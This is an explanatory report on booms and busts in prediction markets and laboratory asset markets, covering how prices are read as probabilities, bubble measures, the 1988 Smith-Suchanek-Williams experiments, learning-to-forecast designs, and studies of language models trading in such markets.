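# Booms, busts and learning in forecasting pools and prediction markets

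## What a boom and bust means in a forecasting pool

A forecasting pool is a group of people whose separate forecasts or trades are combined into one number, usually the probability that some event will happen. Examples include an exchange for election bets and a panel of experts whose probabilities an organiser averages. The Iowa Electronic Markets, an early exchange for election contracts, forecast US presidential elections between 1988 and 2000 more accurately than opinion polls did, according to research that Mantovani and Filippin cite in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* Some exchanges have also grown large. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, handled more than $9 billion of trades in 2024 and had roughly 450,000 active traders in January 2025.

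A pool's members can also go wrong together. In a boom and bust, their combined forecast climbs well above what the evidence supports and then falls back. In financial markets, economists call this a bubble. The textbook case is the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, and a more recent one is internet shares, which lost more than three quarters of their value between March and the end of 2000. How prone a forecasting pool is to bubbles depends a great deal on what its members are paid for.

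### Reading a price as a probability

The basic instrument of a prediction market is the event contract. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill becomes law by 31 December and nothing otherwise, and that it trades at $0.30. Someone who thinks the bill has a 40% chance expects an average payout of $0.40 per contract, so they have reason to buy. Someone who puts the chance at 20% has reason to sell. The price settles where the number of contracts buyers want equals the number sellers offer, and observers read a price of $0.30 as a 30% chance.

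The economist Charles Manski asked in 2004 what justified that last step. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with a small model. They assume that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% loss hurts a rich trader as much as a poor one. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q, and who faces a price p, then wants to buy

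x = y (q − p) / [p (1 − p)]

contracts, where a negative x means selling. Give two traders $1,000 each and let one believe 40% and the other 20%. At a price of $0.30 the first wants to buy about 476 contracts and the second wants to sell about 476, so the market clears, and 30% is exactly the average of their beliefs. This holds for any number of traders as long as wealth and belief are unrelated. If the optimist has three times the pessimist's money, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth, here $0.35. That may be an improvement if people got rich by forecasting well, and it is a distortion if they got rich some other way.

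The result depends on the assumption about risk. Manski had considered traders who are indifferent to risk and stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At $0.30 a buyer risks 30 cents a contract and a seller risks 70, so the same budget covers more than twice as many contracts for a buyer, and the market clears only when 70% of the traders are sellers. The price then equals the 70th percentile of beliefs and gives little information about the average. At this price, the average belief is about 9% if the sellers are certain that the bill will fail and the buyers think its chances are barely better than 30%. It is about 51% if the buyers are certain that the bill will pass and the sellers put its chances just below 30%.

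Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as the worst case, and their simulations support that view. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points and traders had more ordinary attitudes to risk, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The gap widened when people disagreed more and when the price came near $0 or $1. Very cautious traders push prices toward $0 or $1, and bold ones push them toward $0.50. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, while about 62% of Americans in polls thought him the likelier winner. These figures are compatible because many people can each think an outcome only slightly more likely than not. Under a range of assumptions about risk and the spread of opinion, both fit an average belief of 54% to 59% that Bush would win.

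The trading rules can also affect how the price combines traders' beliefs. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied exchanges where everyone trades with an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices by formula. It found that under one common model of risk aversion, the price converges to the geometric mean of beliefs instead of the ordinary average.

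Mantovani and Filippin tested the theory in a laboratory with 440 people. Groups of eleven traded a contract that paid out if an urn held mostly blue marbles, and each trader had a private clue about the urn. When traders could see one another's offers and deals, closing prices did not differ significantly from the average belief that the clues justified. When they submitted orders without seeing anyone else's, prices stayed too close to 50%. Attitudes to risk made no detectable difference, but with twenty markets on each side of the comparison, the test was likely to detect only a large effect. These results give decent support for reading mid-range prices as average beliefs, at least where trading is open.

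The average belief may still be wrong. A price can accurately reflect the opinion of a crowd whose members have convinced one another of something without good evidence.

### Fundamental value, and two ways to define a bubble

Judging that a price is too high requires a standard independent of the crowd. That standard is the asset's fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth to someone who holds it to the end. For a share, this is the dividends the owner can expect, with later payments discounted. An event contract pays once, either $1 or nothing, so its fundamental value before any discount for waiting is the event's probability given the available evidence.

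Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, sets out why an asset with a known end date should never stray far from this value. A rational buyer pays no more today than the discounted amount he expects from tomorrow's price plus any payment in between:

price today = expected (price tomorrow + payment tomorrow) / (1 + r)

where r is the return he requires. The same equation holds tomorrow, and the day after, so one can keep substituting until the asset expires. After that date its price is zero, and all that remains on the right-hand side is the expected payments. In terms of the contract on the bill: nobody sensible pays $0.60 on the last day for a 30% chance of $1, so nobody should pay it the day before in the hope of reselling, and so on back to the start.

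The argument is tidy but has several weaknesses, most of which Brunnermeier points out himself. It assumes that doubters can sell as much as they like and that people reason backwards from the end, which players in laboratory games often fail to do. Each trader may also know that a price is too high without knowing that the others know it, and so can reasonably hope to sell before they do.

Economists do not agree on what to call the result. Baumann and Janischewski (2025), in *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, sorted 122 papers by how they define a bubble. Most define it as a gap between price and fundamental value, but some look only at whether the price had a long rise followed by a crash. A price that stays put while fundamental value falls is a bubble only under the first definition, while one that follows fundamental value through a long rise and a crash is a bubble only under the second.

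The second case is the dangerous one for forecasts, because probabilities are supposed to move. Suppose the contract on the bill goes from $0.30 to $0.80 after a favourable committee vote, then drops to zero when a senator changes sides. The chart looks like a bubble, but the price may have been right every day. The outcome doesn't show whether it was, because events with a true 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Eugene Fama, the economist most associated with the view that markets price assets correctly, has complained that the word "bubble" drives him nuts, roughly because people who paid high prices for internet shares had an argument for doing so at the time. In this report, "boom and bust" therefore means only a rise well above fundamental value followed by a fall back, without evidence that justified both moves.

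### Measuring the gap

Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in large part because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows the fundamental value exactly. The simplest measure of mispricing is the average price divided by the average fundamental value. A ratio of 1.25 means the asset was overpriced by 25% on average.

Stöckl, Huber and Kirchler (2010), in *Bubble measures in experimental asset markets*, found that none of the measures then in use allowed fair comparison between experiments of different lengths and with different payoffs. They proposed two replacements. For a market with N periods, where P is the average price in a period (weighted by the volume of trade) and FV the fundamental value,

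relative absolute deviation (RAD) = (1/N) × Σ |P − FV| / |average FV|

relative deviation (RD) = (1/N) × Σ (P − FV) / |average FV|

RAD counts every error, while RD lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the evidence on the bill never changes and its probability stays at 30% for four weeks, while the weekly price runs $0.30, $0.60, $0.45, $0.15. The average price is $0.375, so RD is 25%. The absolute errors are 0, 30, 15 and 15 cents, which average 15 cents, so RAD is 50%. Neither number shows the shape of the episode, so experimenters also report the amplitude. Huber, Bindra and Kleinlercher, in their *Appendix to 'Design-features of bubble-prone experimental asset markets with a constant FV'*, calculate it as the highest relative deviation minus an earlier low point. Here the price climbs from $0.30 to $0.60, so the amplitude is 100%.

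All such percentages should be treated with some caution, because measured mispricing depends on which side of the trade is treated as money. Powell (2014), in *Measuring mispricing in experimental markets*, gives the example of a share worth 1 euro that trades at 1 euro and then at 2. The shares are overpriced by 50% when counted in euros but by 33% when counted in shares. He proposes a geometric average, which gives 41% either way. In one experimental market that he reanalysed, relative deviation showed 16.7% overpricing by one count and 13.7% underpricing by the other.

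The problem is worse for event contracts, because every "yes" has a matching "no". A "yes" at $0.60 with a true value of $0.30 is overpriced by 100%, while the "no", at $0.40 with a true value of $0.70, is underpriced by only 43%. For probabilities, it is often clearer to report the difference between price and true value, which here is 30 points for both contracts.

### What each kind of pool pays for

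Nearly all the evidence on booms and busts comes from three kinds of pool, including trading markets and prediction markets. In a trading market, people buy and sell an asset that lasts for many periods, such as a share. The owner earns dividends while holding the asset and receives the sale price when selling it. In a prediction market, people trade event contracts. Each contract pays its owner $1 or nothing at resolution, when the question is settled, but the owner can also sell it earlier at the market price.

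In a panel there is nothing to sell. Members submit probabilities, and if the organiser pays them for accuracy, a scoring rule turns each answer into points once the outcome is known. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a large example, Probability Football, a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players estimated each team's chance of winning every game of an American football season. A player who gave the probability q received

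100 − 400 (w − q)²

points, where w is 1 if the team won and 0 if it lost. Consider a player who believes that the chance is 30% in a contest where everybody else is saying 60%. If he answers 30%, he expects 16 points. If he goes along with the others, he expects to lose 20. The rule punishes him for every step away from what he believes, and the other players' answers do not enter the formula at all.

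The three kinds of pool differ on this point. A forecaster who earns money only from the outcome has no reason to follow the crowd unless it knows something he doesn't. But a trader who plans to resell can profit by following it. If he believes the contract on the bill is worth $0.30 but expects it to trade at $0.70 next week, he should buy at $0.60, and his purchase helps push the price up. When many traders think this way, their forecasts of the price start to move it. There is evidence that sophisticated investors do this with real money. Brunnermeier cites his earlier work with Stefan Nagel, which found that hedge funds were heavily invested in expensive technology shares between 1998 and 2000, when the efficient-market view implies they should have been betting against those shares.

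When people are scored against one another, the prize also affects whether they stay close to the crowd or move away from it. A fund manager whose clients leave after a bad quarter has reason to stay close to his rivals. Probability Football gave cash only to the top three players, which gave people a reason to stand out. About 40% of all players declared a team certain to win or certain to lose in at least a tenth of their games. This was a poor strategy, as those players made up only 5% of the people who finished in the top twentieth.

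Paying people by outcome removes one motive for herding, but it doesn't make them think independently. In the marble experiment, Mantovani and Filippin asked traders for their beliefs again after each market closed and rewarded accurate answers. The traders' beliefs moved toward the price they had just seen and, on the whole, away from the truth, especially among those who had held the best clues. Brunnermeier also notes that bubbles have formed in laboratory markets where nobody was allowed to resell.

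### Why a distant resolution weakens the tie to the outcome

Traders in a prediction market can make money from the event's outcome or by selling to other traders, and the time to resolution shifts the balance between the two. Suppose a trader puts an event at 30% and expects to be able to sell the contract for $0.50 next spring. If he is 90% sure he will hold it until resolution, the contract is worth 0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $0.50, or $0.32, to him. If resolution is years away and he gives himself only a 20% chance of holding it that long, it is worth 0.2 × $0.30 + 0.8 × $0.50, or $0.46. He still puts the event at 30%, but $0.40 of the $0.46 now comes from what he expects other traders to pay.

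William Wilson and Philip Wallach made this point about a contract on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 presidential election. According to Institutional Economics' *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices*, they argued that the contract's price two years before the election, equivalent to 22%, reflected what traders thought other bettors would later pay. They suggested that some buyers may have expected only a few weeks of good news for her. This is their interpretation, and they do not measure how many buyers were thinking this way.

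A distant resolution date also discourages traders from correcting a wrong price. Someone who sells a contract at $0.60 on an event with a 30% chance expects to make 30 cents. But he has to put up 40 cents to cover a possible loss, forgo what that money could earn elsewhere, and hold the position through any further rise in price. If the price reaches $0.80 before it falls, he may have to close his position at a loss even if he is right about the event. Brunnermeier calls this noise trader risk, and it leads traders who care about short-term results to correct an overpriced asset only in part.

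A panel avoids the resale problem because its members hold nothing to sell, but a score that arrives in twenty years is a weak reward for careful work today. Some organisers therefore use reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This makes payment depend on the crowd's opinion again.

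## Bubbles when small groups trade a long-lived asset

The best-known laboratory bubbles formed in markets where traders were told the asset's expected value. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988), Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams gave small groups of volunteers cash and shares to trade. The shares paid dividends by a lottery whose odds everyone knew, and before each period the computer showed traders how much a share could be expected to pay from then on. In 14 of 22 experiments, prices rose well above that amount and then crashed.

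### The 1988 market

Each market had nine or twelve traders and lasted 15 or 30 four-minute trading periods. Traders could post an offer to buy or sell one share, or accept the best offer on the screen. At the end of each period, every share paid the same dividend, which the computer drew from four equally likely amounts. Shares and cash carried over to the next period, and after the last period the experimenters paid traders the money they had accumulated. Traders could not spend cash they did not have or sell shares they did not own.

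Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, review the experiments and give the figures for one version. The dividend averaged $0.24, the market ran for 15 periods, and a share was worthless once it had paid its last dividend. Working back from the end gives its fundamental value. In period 15 one dividend remains, so a share is worth $0.24. In period 14 two remain, so it is worth $0.48. In general,

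value in period t = $0.24 × (15 − t + 1)

which makes a share worth $3.60 in period 1 and $1.92 in period 8.

*Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Duffy and Ünver, 2003) describes another version with the same starting value. The dividend averaged $0.12 and the experimenters bought back each share for $1.80 at the end, so the value began at 15 × $0.12 + $1.80 = $3.60. Three traders started with three shares and $2.25, three with two shares and $5.85, and three with one share and $9.45. At $3.60 a share, each portfolio was worth $13.05. Traders who cared only about expected earnings had nothing to gain from trading at fundamental value, and at any other price one side would expect to lose.

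First-time traders nevertheless traded heavily. The average price usually started below fundamental value, soon passed it, and stayed high through the middle of the session while the value kept falling. The price then dropped steeply in the last few periods. Porter and Smith report that prices reached two to three times fundamental value and that the average share changed hands five or six times. At two and a half times its value, a share in period 8 would cost $4.80, more than it was worth at the start, when all 15 dividends were still to come.

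Smith, Suchanek and Williams also used the traders as a kind of forecasting pool, asking them to predict the next period's average price and offering a prize for the best record. On average, the traders predicted rising prices early on, but they missed the jumps and turning points and adjusted their forecasts one period late. Comparing the number of offers to buy with the number of offers to sell worked better. When there were more offers to buy, the price tended to rise in the next period, and this measure often gave warning of a turn. But it explained between 4% and 63% of the variation in price changes, depending on the experiment, and when Porter and Smith pooled their data, they could not reject the possibility that it had no effect.

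Experimenters then tried to get rid of the bubbles. Giving every trader the same starting portfolio made no significant difference. Replacing the random dividend with a fixed one didn't significantly lower the peak of the bubbles, and it made them last longer. Each of these tests had only three or four first-time groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Business people, corporate executives and professional share dealers did no better than students, and one of the worst bubbles in the original series came from a group of small-business owners in Tucson, Arizona. The most dependable remedy was to have the same group trade again.

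### Resale, confusion and having nothing else to do

One explanation is that traders speculate on resale. A trader who understands the dividends may still pay $4.80 for a share worth $1.92 if he expects to sell it for $5. Backward reasoning rules this out only if traders trust one another to follow it. Porter and Smith favour a version of this view, in which showing everyone the same dividend value on the screen did not give them the same expectations about the price.

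One experiment tested whether a few informed traders could correct the price, as they should if bubbles arise because traders doubt one another. Three graduate students read the 1988 paper, were told the number of offers each period, and could sell borrowed shares if they bought them back by the end. They traded against six or nine people without this preparation. When those people were first-time traders, the bubble continued even after the students reached the limit on selling, which they did by period 11. The students then had to buy shares back, which kept the price above fundamental value in the final period. When the others had already traded in one such market, the students did bring prices close to fundamental value. Allowing everyone to sell borrowed shares didn't significantly shrink bubbles, and lending first-time traders money to buy shares made bubbles larger.

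These results show that people bought heavily, but not why. To investigate the reason, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott (2001) banned resale in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets*. They made each participant either a buyer or a seller, so buyers had to keep their shares and could earn money from them only through dividends. Bubbles and crashes still occurred. They concluded that the traders' own behaviour was partly irrational, and that the bubbles could be explained without assuming that traders doubted one another's rationality.

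This is good evidence that a bubble can form without resale. Resale may still contribute to bubbles where the rules allow it, and Lei, Noussair and Plott say their data do not rule out a deliberate pursuit of trading profits in such experiments. We also can't tell from the resale ban what the buyers were thinking. Some may have misunderstood the dividends, and others may have enjoyed the gamble. The experiments with fixed dividends are some evidence against the second explanation, because bubbles rose about as high and lasted longer when the dividends weren't random. But those markets allowed resale, so buyers could still gamble on the price.

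Participants in a laboratory market may also trade because they have nothing else to do. Lei, Noussair and Plott tested this by opening a second market for an unrelated good, and they attributed much of the trading in the usual design to the lack of any other activity. Bubbles were least likely when they combined the second market with the ban on resale, but some still occurred.

Porter and Smith reasonably object that the boredom explanation predicts trading but not prices. Bored people could just as well trade at $1.92. Trading also falls sharply when a group repeats the market, although its members have no more to do than before. A fee of $0.20 per trade lowered the peak of the bubble without significantly reducing its length or the amount of trading, but only two first-time groups faced the fee. Boredom therefore seems to explain the heavy trading better than the inflated prices.

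Confusion about the asset is harder to test directly, because experimenters cannot easily switch it off. Duffy and Ünver approached it from the other end and asked how little understanding a bubble requires. They replaced the people with simple computer programs that choose at random whether to buy or sell, with selling becoming more likely as the session goes on. Each program then names a price:

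offer = (1 − α) × random amount + α × last period's average price

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the program gives the last price. The random amount lies between zero and κ times the current fundamental value, where κ is constant. A program with too little cash bids what it has.

The simulated prices closely resemble the human ones, although the programs have no means of planning resales or recognizing a bubble. Offers start low because there is no earlier price to base them on, then climb toward the average of the random amounts. As fundamental value falls, the weight on last period's price keeps new offers high. Later there are fewer buyers, and trading and prices decline.

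An important limitation of the simulation is that it assumes overpricing. If κ were 2, the random amounts would average exactly the fundamental value and prices would settle there. If κ is 3, they average one and a half times that value. Duffy and Ünver set κ above 2 to match the human data, so the simulation can't explain why people offer too much. It does show that if people offer too much for any reason and are influenced by the last price, that is enough to produce the slow start, long boom and late fall.

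Confusion or some other mistake about value probably accounts for at least part of these bubbles, because banning resale did not eliminate them. Speculation probably adds to them, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes when both are possible.

### Language models in the same kind of market

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with large language models, using a variant in which fundamental value stays constant. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 units of cash with equal probability, or 0.7 on average, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters redeem every share for 14 units. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 in interest each period, a share is always worth 14.

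They first ran 19 markets with people, averaging 18 traders each. The average price was 31.3, more than twice fundamental value, and the highest was 102. Traders knew the redemption price, which stayed on their screens throughout. The asset's fundamental value never fell in these markets, so failing to notice a falling value can't be the whole explanation for human bubbles.

Each language-model market contained 20 copies of a single model. There were six models, apparently with three markets each. Henning and colleagues measured mispricing by the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the price and 14.

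| Traders | Mean squared error | What prices did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | fell below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | steady rise without a crash |
| People (average price) | 429.8 | large bubble |

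The square roots of these figures give a typical error, in units of cash, of about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5 for GPT-3.5 and 21 for people. The GPT-3.5 figure looks too high, because the same paper's summary statistics show its prices averaging 16.5 with little variation, which implies a mean squared error of about 7 and a typical error of about 2.6. Correcting it would widen the gap between the models and people.

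Some of that gap may arise because people had 20 seconds to enter their orders each period, while the models could write out plans and reasoning first. Twenty copies of one model are also likely to trade more alike than 18 strangers. Henning and colleagues therefore ran three mixed markets with four copies of each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a clear bubble, which peaked lower than the bubbles in the human markets.

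Language models look much less dependable in a larger replication, Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which used almost the same design with 14 models and 20 periods. Averaged over all the markets, prices rose above 14 and later fell back. The mean squared error was 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 but 106.0 for GPT-4o Mini and 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1's typical error was therefore almost 11 units, about half the human error in the earlier study. The newer Llama 3.3 70B had a mean squared error of 0.05. Mixing models reduced mispricing in some markets, but in others mispricing was about as bad as when the more bubble-prone model traded alone.

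The models also wrote down their plans, which give some evidence about whether they bought shares to resell them. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score these notes from 0 to 1 for different kinds of reasoning. The score for buying an overpriced share to resell it was 0.21 higher when the price was above 14. These notes may describe a trade without being the reason for it. The effect of instructions is stronger evidence: telling the models to follow price trends and ride the bubble made mispricing worse, while telling them to focus on fundamental value reduced it.

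It isn't clear how much this reveals about people. The models' training data include finance textbooks and accounts of the 1988 experiments, as Ouyang and Sui acknowledge, so a model may be repeating a familiar story about bubbles or, just as easily, the textbook answer that a share is worth 14. Most of the models in both studies are also old by now. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in a different kind of market where participants only forecast prices. The results again ranged from stable prices to human-like bubbles.

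### How the asset differs from an event contract

A share in these laboratory markets pays a stream of dividends, while an event contract pays once, on a yes-or-no outcome. An event contract should never trade above its maximum payout of $1, so if the event has an 80% chance, the contract can be overpriced by at most 25%. The only limit on the price of a laboratory share is the traders' cash, which grows with each dividend. An event contract adds no cash to the market until it resolves.

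Traders also know much less about the value of an event contract than about the value of the asset in the 1988 experiments. There, the computer displayed the fundamental value, which fell by the same amount every period. Nobody can display the true probability that a bill will pass, so traders who disagree about it may all be reasoning sensibly from different evidence. Someone who pays $4.80 for $1.92 of expected dividends, however, is either making a mistake or hoping to resell.

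In a study from 2000, Vernon Smith and other colleagues varied how often the asset paid. According to Duffy and Ünver, bubbles were least likely, though still possible, when the asset made just one random payment, after the last trading period. This is the closest these experiments come to an event contract, but the payment was still a lottery whose odds traders knew.

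## How shared forecasts feed back into prices

In the 1988 markets, people forecast prices and also traded on their forecasts, so it is hard to tell whether their forecasting or their trading went wrong. A learning-to-forecast experiment separates the two by having people only forecast prices while a computer trades for them. Some of these experimental markets produced far larger bubbles than the 1988 markets did, with prices up to fifteen times fundamental value, although the participants had nothing to resell and earned money only for accurate forecasts.

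### One round of the experiment

*Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018) describes a version with six people in each market. Each person advises a company that can leave its money in the bank at 4% interest per period or buy a risky asset. The asset pays a dividend of 0 or 10 with equal probability, or 5 on average. Its fundamental value is 125, the sum that would earn 5 in interest at the bank (5/0.04). Participants know the interest rate and the dividend, so they can calculate this value. They also know that higher forecasts raise the price, but they don't know the pricing formula.

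A round, say period 10, runs as follows:

1. Each participant sees the prices up to period 9 and enters a forecast for period 11.
2. The computer calculates how much of the asset each company wants to buy or sell, given its adviser's forecast.
3. The computer finds the price at which purchases equal sales, and this becomes the price for period 10.
4. Once the price for period 11 appears a round later, each participant earns 1300 × (1 − error²/100) points for the forecast, or nothing if the error is more than 10.

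Nobody sees anyone else's forecasts, so participants can influence one another only through the price.

### The pricing rule

The computer buys more for a company when its adviser's forecast implies a larger profit over leaving the money in the bank:

shares wanted = [forecast + average dividend − (1 + r) × price today] / k

Here r is the interest rate and k is a constant that is larger when the companies are more cautious or the asset is riskier. The companies trade only with one another, so the shares they want must add up to zero. Adding the six equations and solving for the price gives

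price today = (average forecast + average dividend) / (1 + r)

The average dividend equals r times the fundamental value, so this is the same as

price today = fundamental value + (average forecast − fundamental value) / (1 + r)

The fraction 1/(1 + r) is the feedback strength, which is how far the price moves when the average forecast moves by one unit. With r = 0.04 it is about 0.96.

Suppose everyone forecasts 150, which is 20% too high. The price is then 125 + 25/1.04, or about 149.04. If they all keep forecasting 150, each misses by less than 1 every period and earns 1,288 of the 1,300 points available.

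A participant who knows the true value can't profit by being the only one to forecast it. If one of the six forecasts 125 while the others stay at 150, the average forecast is 145.8 and the price is about 145. The dissenter misses by 20 and earns nothing, while the others miss by 5 and earn 979 points each. The best forecast in this market is slightly below what the others are about to forecast.

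The correction grows with the interest rate. At 25% interest, with dividends raised to keep the fundamental value at 125, feedback strength would be 0.8. If everyone forecast 150, the price would be 145, and each forecaster would lose a quarter of their pay for the error.

It also matters whether a high forecast raises or lowers the price. *Experiments on Expectations in Macroeconomics and Finance* (Assenza, Bao and colleagues, 2014) reviews a 2009 experiment by Peter Heemeijer and colleagues that compared two kinds of market, both with a fundamental value of 60. In one, a forecast 20 points too high raised the price by 19, as in an asset market. In the other, it lowered the price by 19, as happens when farmers who expect high prices plant more and create a glut. A shared forecast of 80 was therefore off by about 1 point in the asset market and by 39 in the crop market. Prices in the crop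 markets quickly settled at 60, while each group in the asset markets agreed on a wrong price. The markets were otherwise equivalent, so this is good evidence that the feedback, and not just poor forecasting, keeps prices wrong.

### Trend-following against adaptive expectations

A high feedback strength lets a wrong price last, but it doesn't by itself create a boom. That depends on how people forecast. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, simulated several simple rules. Under adaptive expectations, people move their last forecast part of the way toward the latest price:

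new forecast = last forecast + 0.65 × (latest price − last forecast)

Under trend-following, they expect the latest price change to continue:

new forecast = latest price + 1.3 × (latest price − price before it)

Suppose that the price has been 125, that everyone has been forecasting 125, and that a random disturbance lifts the price to 130 in period 2. If everyone then follows the trend, they forecast 130 + 1.3 × 5 = 136.5, and the pricing rule turns this into a price of 136.1. If everyone uses adaptive expectations, they forecast 128.25 and the price is 128.1. Repeating the calculation gives the following prices:

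| Period | Everyone follows the trend | Everyone uses adaptive expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| 3 | 136.1 | 128.1 |
| 4 | 143.2 | 128.0 |
| 5 | 151.4 | 128.0 |
| 6 | 160.7 | 127.9 |
| 8 | 181.9 | 127.8 |
| 12 | 228.1 | 127.5 |
| 16 | 253.2 | 127.2 |
| 20 | 205.5 | 127.0 |
| 22 | 133.9 | 126.9 |

Only trend-following produces a boom and bust. The price doubles and then loses almost the whole gain in six periods, although nobody receives any news or changes their method. Each period, the pricing rule removes about 4% of the gap between the average forecast and the fundamental value. This pull is too weak to matter early in the boom, but by period 16 it reaches about 5 points, enough to stop the rise. Forecasters keep extending the latest change, which then drives the price down.

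The result depends on how strongly people extend the trend. With a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 1.3, the price peaks at about 132 and drifts back.

Participants also earn few points in a boom this fast, because they forecast two periods beyond the last price they have seen. In period 8, the trend-followers forecast 184 for period 9, the price turns out to be 193.5, and they earn only 177 points each. Someone who repeated the latest known price would have missed by about 23, and someone who insisted on 125 by nearly 70, and neither would have earned anything. Trend-following can therefore be each person's best choice even though it leaves everyone with few points.

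### Six forecasters, with and without robot traders

Human groups produced some of the same patterns. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005), in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, ran markets of six people with 5% interest and a fundamental value of 60. They added robot traders, which always traded as if the price would return to 60. According to Assenza and colleagues, the robots' share of the market grew with the gap between price and fundamental value:

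robots' share = 1 − exp(−gap/200)

At a gap of 20, the robots made up about 10% of the market, which lowered the weight of the human forecasts in the price from 0.95 to 0.86. Some groups converged slowly on 60, while others oscillated around it, either steadily or with shrinking swings. Forecasts could not exceed 100, which ruled out a very large bubble.

The same researchers removed the robots in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments* (2008). There were six groups, again with six people each. Large bubbles formed in five of them, with the highest prices around 900. The booms ended when participants' forecasts hit a limit of 1,000 that the experimenters had not told them about. In the remaining group, one person's sudden high forecasts made the price jump around too much for a long boom to develop.

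The pricing rule suggests that the robots helped make the markets of 2005 calmer. But the experimenters also raised the limit on forecasts from 100 to 1,000, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

Most of the bubbles in the 2008 experiment involved forecasting errors. In theory, a price can rise above fundamental value without such errors if the gap grows at exactly the rate of interest, but Assenza and colleagues report that prices in four of the six groups grew much faster than that. Trend-following fits the forecasts better, and members of each group extended the trend in similar ways although they never saw one another's forecasts.

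### Forecasting, trading or both

The computer always trades correctly on the forecasts it receives, which real investors may not do. *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments* (Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, 2017) tested whether this matters in 24 markets of six people each, all with a fundamental value of 66. In eight markets people only forecast the price, in eight they only chose how much to buy or sell, and in eight they did both. Where they did both, a coin flip at the end decided whether a participant was paid for forecasting or trading.

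The average distance between price and fundamental value was 9.5% when people only forecast, 24.7% when they only traded and 36.0% when they did both. Prices stayed below 100 in all but three markets, where people did both. Two of these peaked at almost 150 and the third at 225, about three and a half times fundamental value.

The forecasting-only markets were clearly the most accurate. It is less clear that both forecasting and trading is worse than trading alone, because the market that reached 225 accounts for the whole difference between the two averages. Without that market, the average for doing both falls to 23.9%.

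People seem to have made further mistakes when trading. Most of those who both forecast and traded did not buy or sell the amount their own forecast called for. In one trading-only market, the price settled at about 40. At that price, the asset paid a dividend of 3.3 per period, while the same money in the bank would have earned 2. Buying was profitable, but on average the traders bought almost nothing. Some may have thought that an asset is worth buying only when its price is about to rise.

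These results also show that feedback strength alone doesn't determine the size of a bubble. It was about 0.95 here, as in 2008, but the forecasting-only markets had no large bubbles. One likely reason is that people forecast one period ahead instead of two, which generally makes prices steadier.

### Switching to the rule that has lately worked

Prices in some groups oscillated for a while and then settled down. If everyone had used a fixed rule, each market would have followed one pattern throughout. Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes explained this change in pattern with a model in which people move toward whichever forecasting rule has recently been most accurate.

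Assenza and colleagues set out the model, which has four rules. One is adaptive expectations, and two are trend-following with coefficients of 0.4 and 1.3. The fourth starts from the midpoint between the latest price and the average of all past prices, then adds the latest price change. This anchor makes it better at predicting turning points. Each rule has a score that depends on its errors:

score = −(latest error)² + 0.7 × previous score

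The scores then determine how many people use each rule:

new share = 0.9 × old share + 0.1 × exp(0.4 × score) / (sum of exp(0.4 × score) over all four rules)

The 0.9 means only a tenth of the forecasters reconsider their rule in any period. Those who do mostly choose the rule with the best score. If a rule starts with a quarter of the forecasters and clearly beats the others every period, its share reaches about 74% after ten periods.

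Switching between forecasting rules can make a boom reinforce itself. When prices start to rise, trend-following has the smallest errors and gains users. More trend-followers make the price rise faster, which increases the errors of everyone else. In a quiet market, the adaptive rule can have the smallest errors, and the market stays quiet as more people adopt it. The model reproduces both outcomes from the 2005 experiment. For a market where the oscillations died away, most people in the model start with strong trend-following, move to the anchored rule and end with adaptive expectations.

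A model with four rules and several adjustable numbers can fit many price charts, so a good fit is only moderate evidence for it. Individual forecasts give the model some direct support. In the larger markets that Bao and colleagues ran in 2014, one woman began by repeating the latest price and then started to extend the trend. In period 31, she realised that this earned her nothing during a bubble and began forecasting zero to try to bring the price down. Her case does not fit the model well, because she was no longer trying to predict the price. Another participant followed the trend for half the session and then switched to forecasts anchored at about 300, which fits the model fairly well.

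### What group size does

In a group of six, one odd forecast can move the price noticeably. Larger groups dilute each person's influence, and they should also be more accurate if individual errors are independent and cancel out. But if everyone extends the same trend, adding people doesn't help.

Bao and colleagues repeated the 2008 design with seven groups of 21 to 32 people. Six groups had large bubbles, with prices close to 955, the highest the forecast limit allowed. These bubbles peaked sooner than in the groups of six, typically in periods 13 to 16 instead of 22 to 38. One reason may be that people expected a rise from the start. Of the 182 participants, 132 forecast a higher price for period 2 than for period 1 before they had seen any price. After the first crash, most of these markets had several smaller bubbles and ended near 300, still five times fundamental value.

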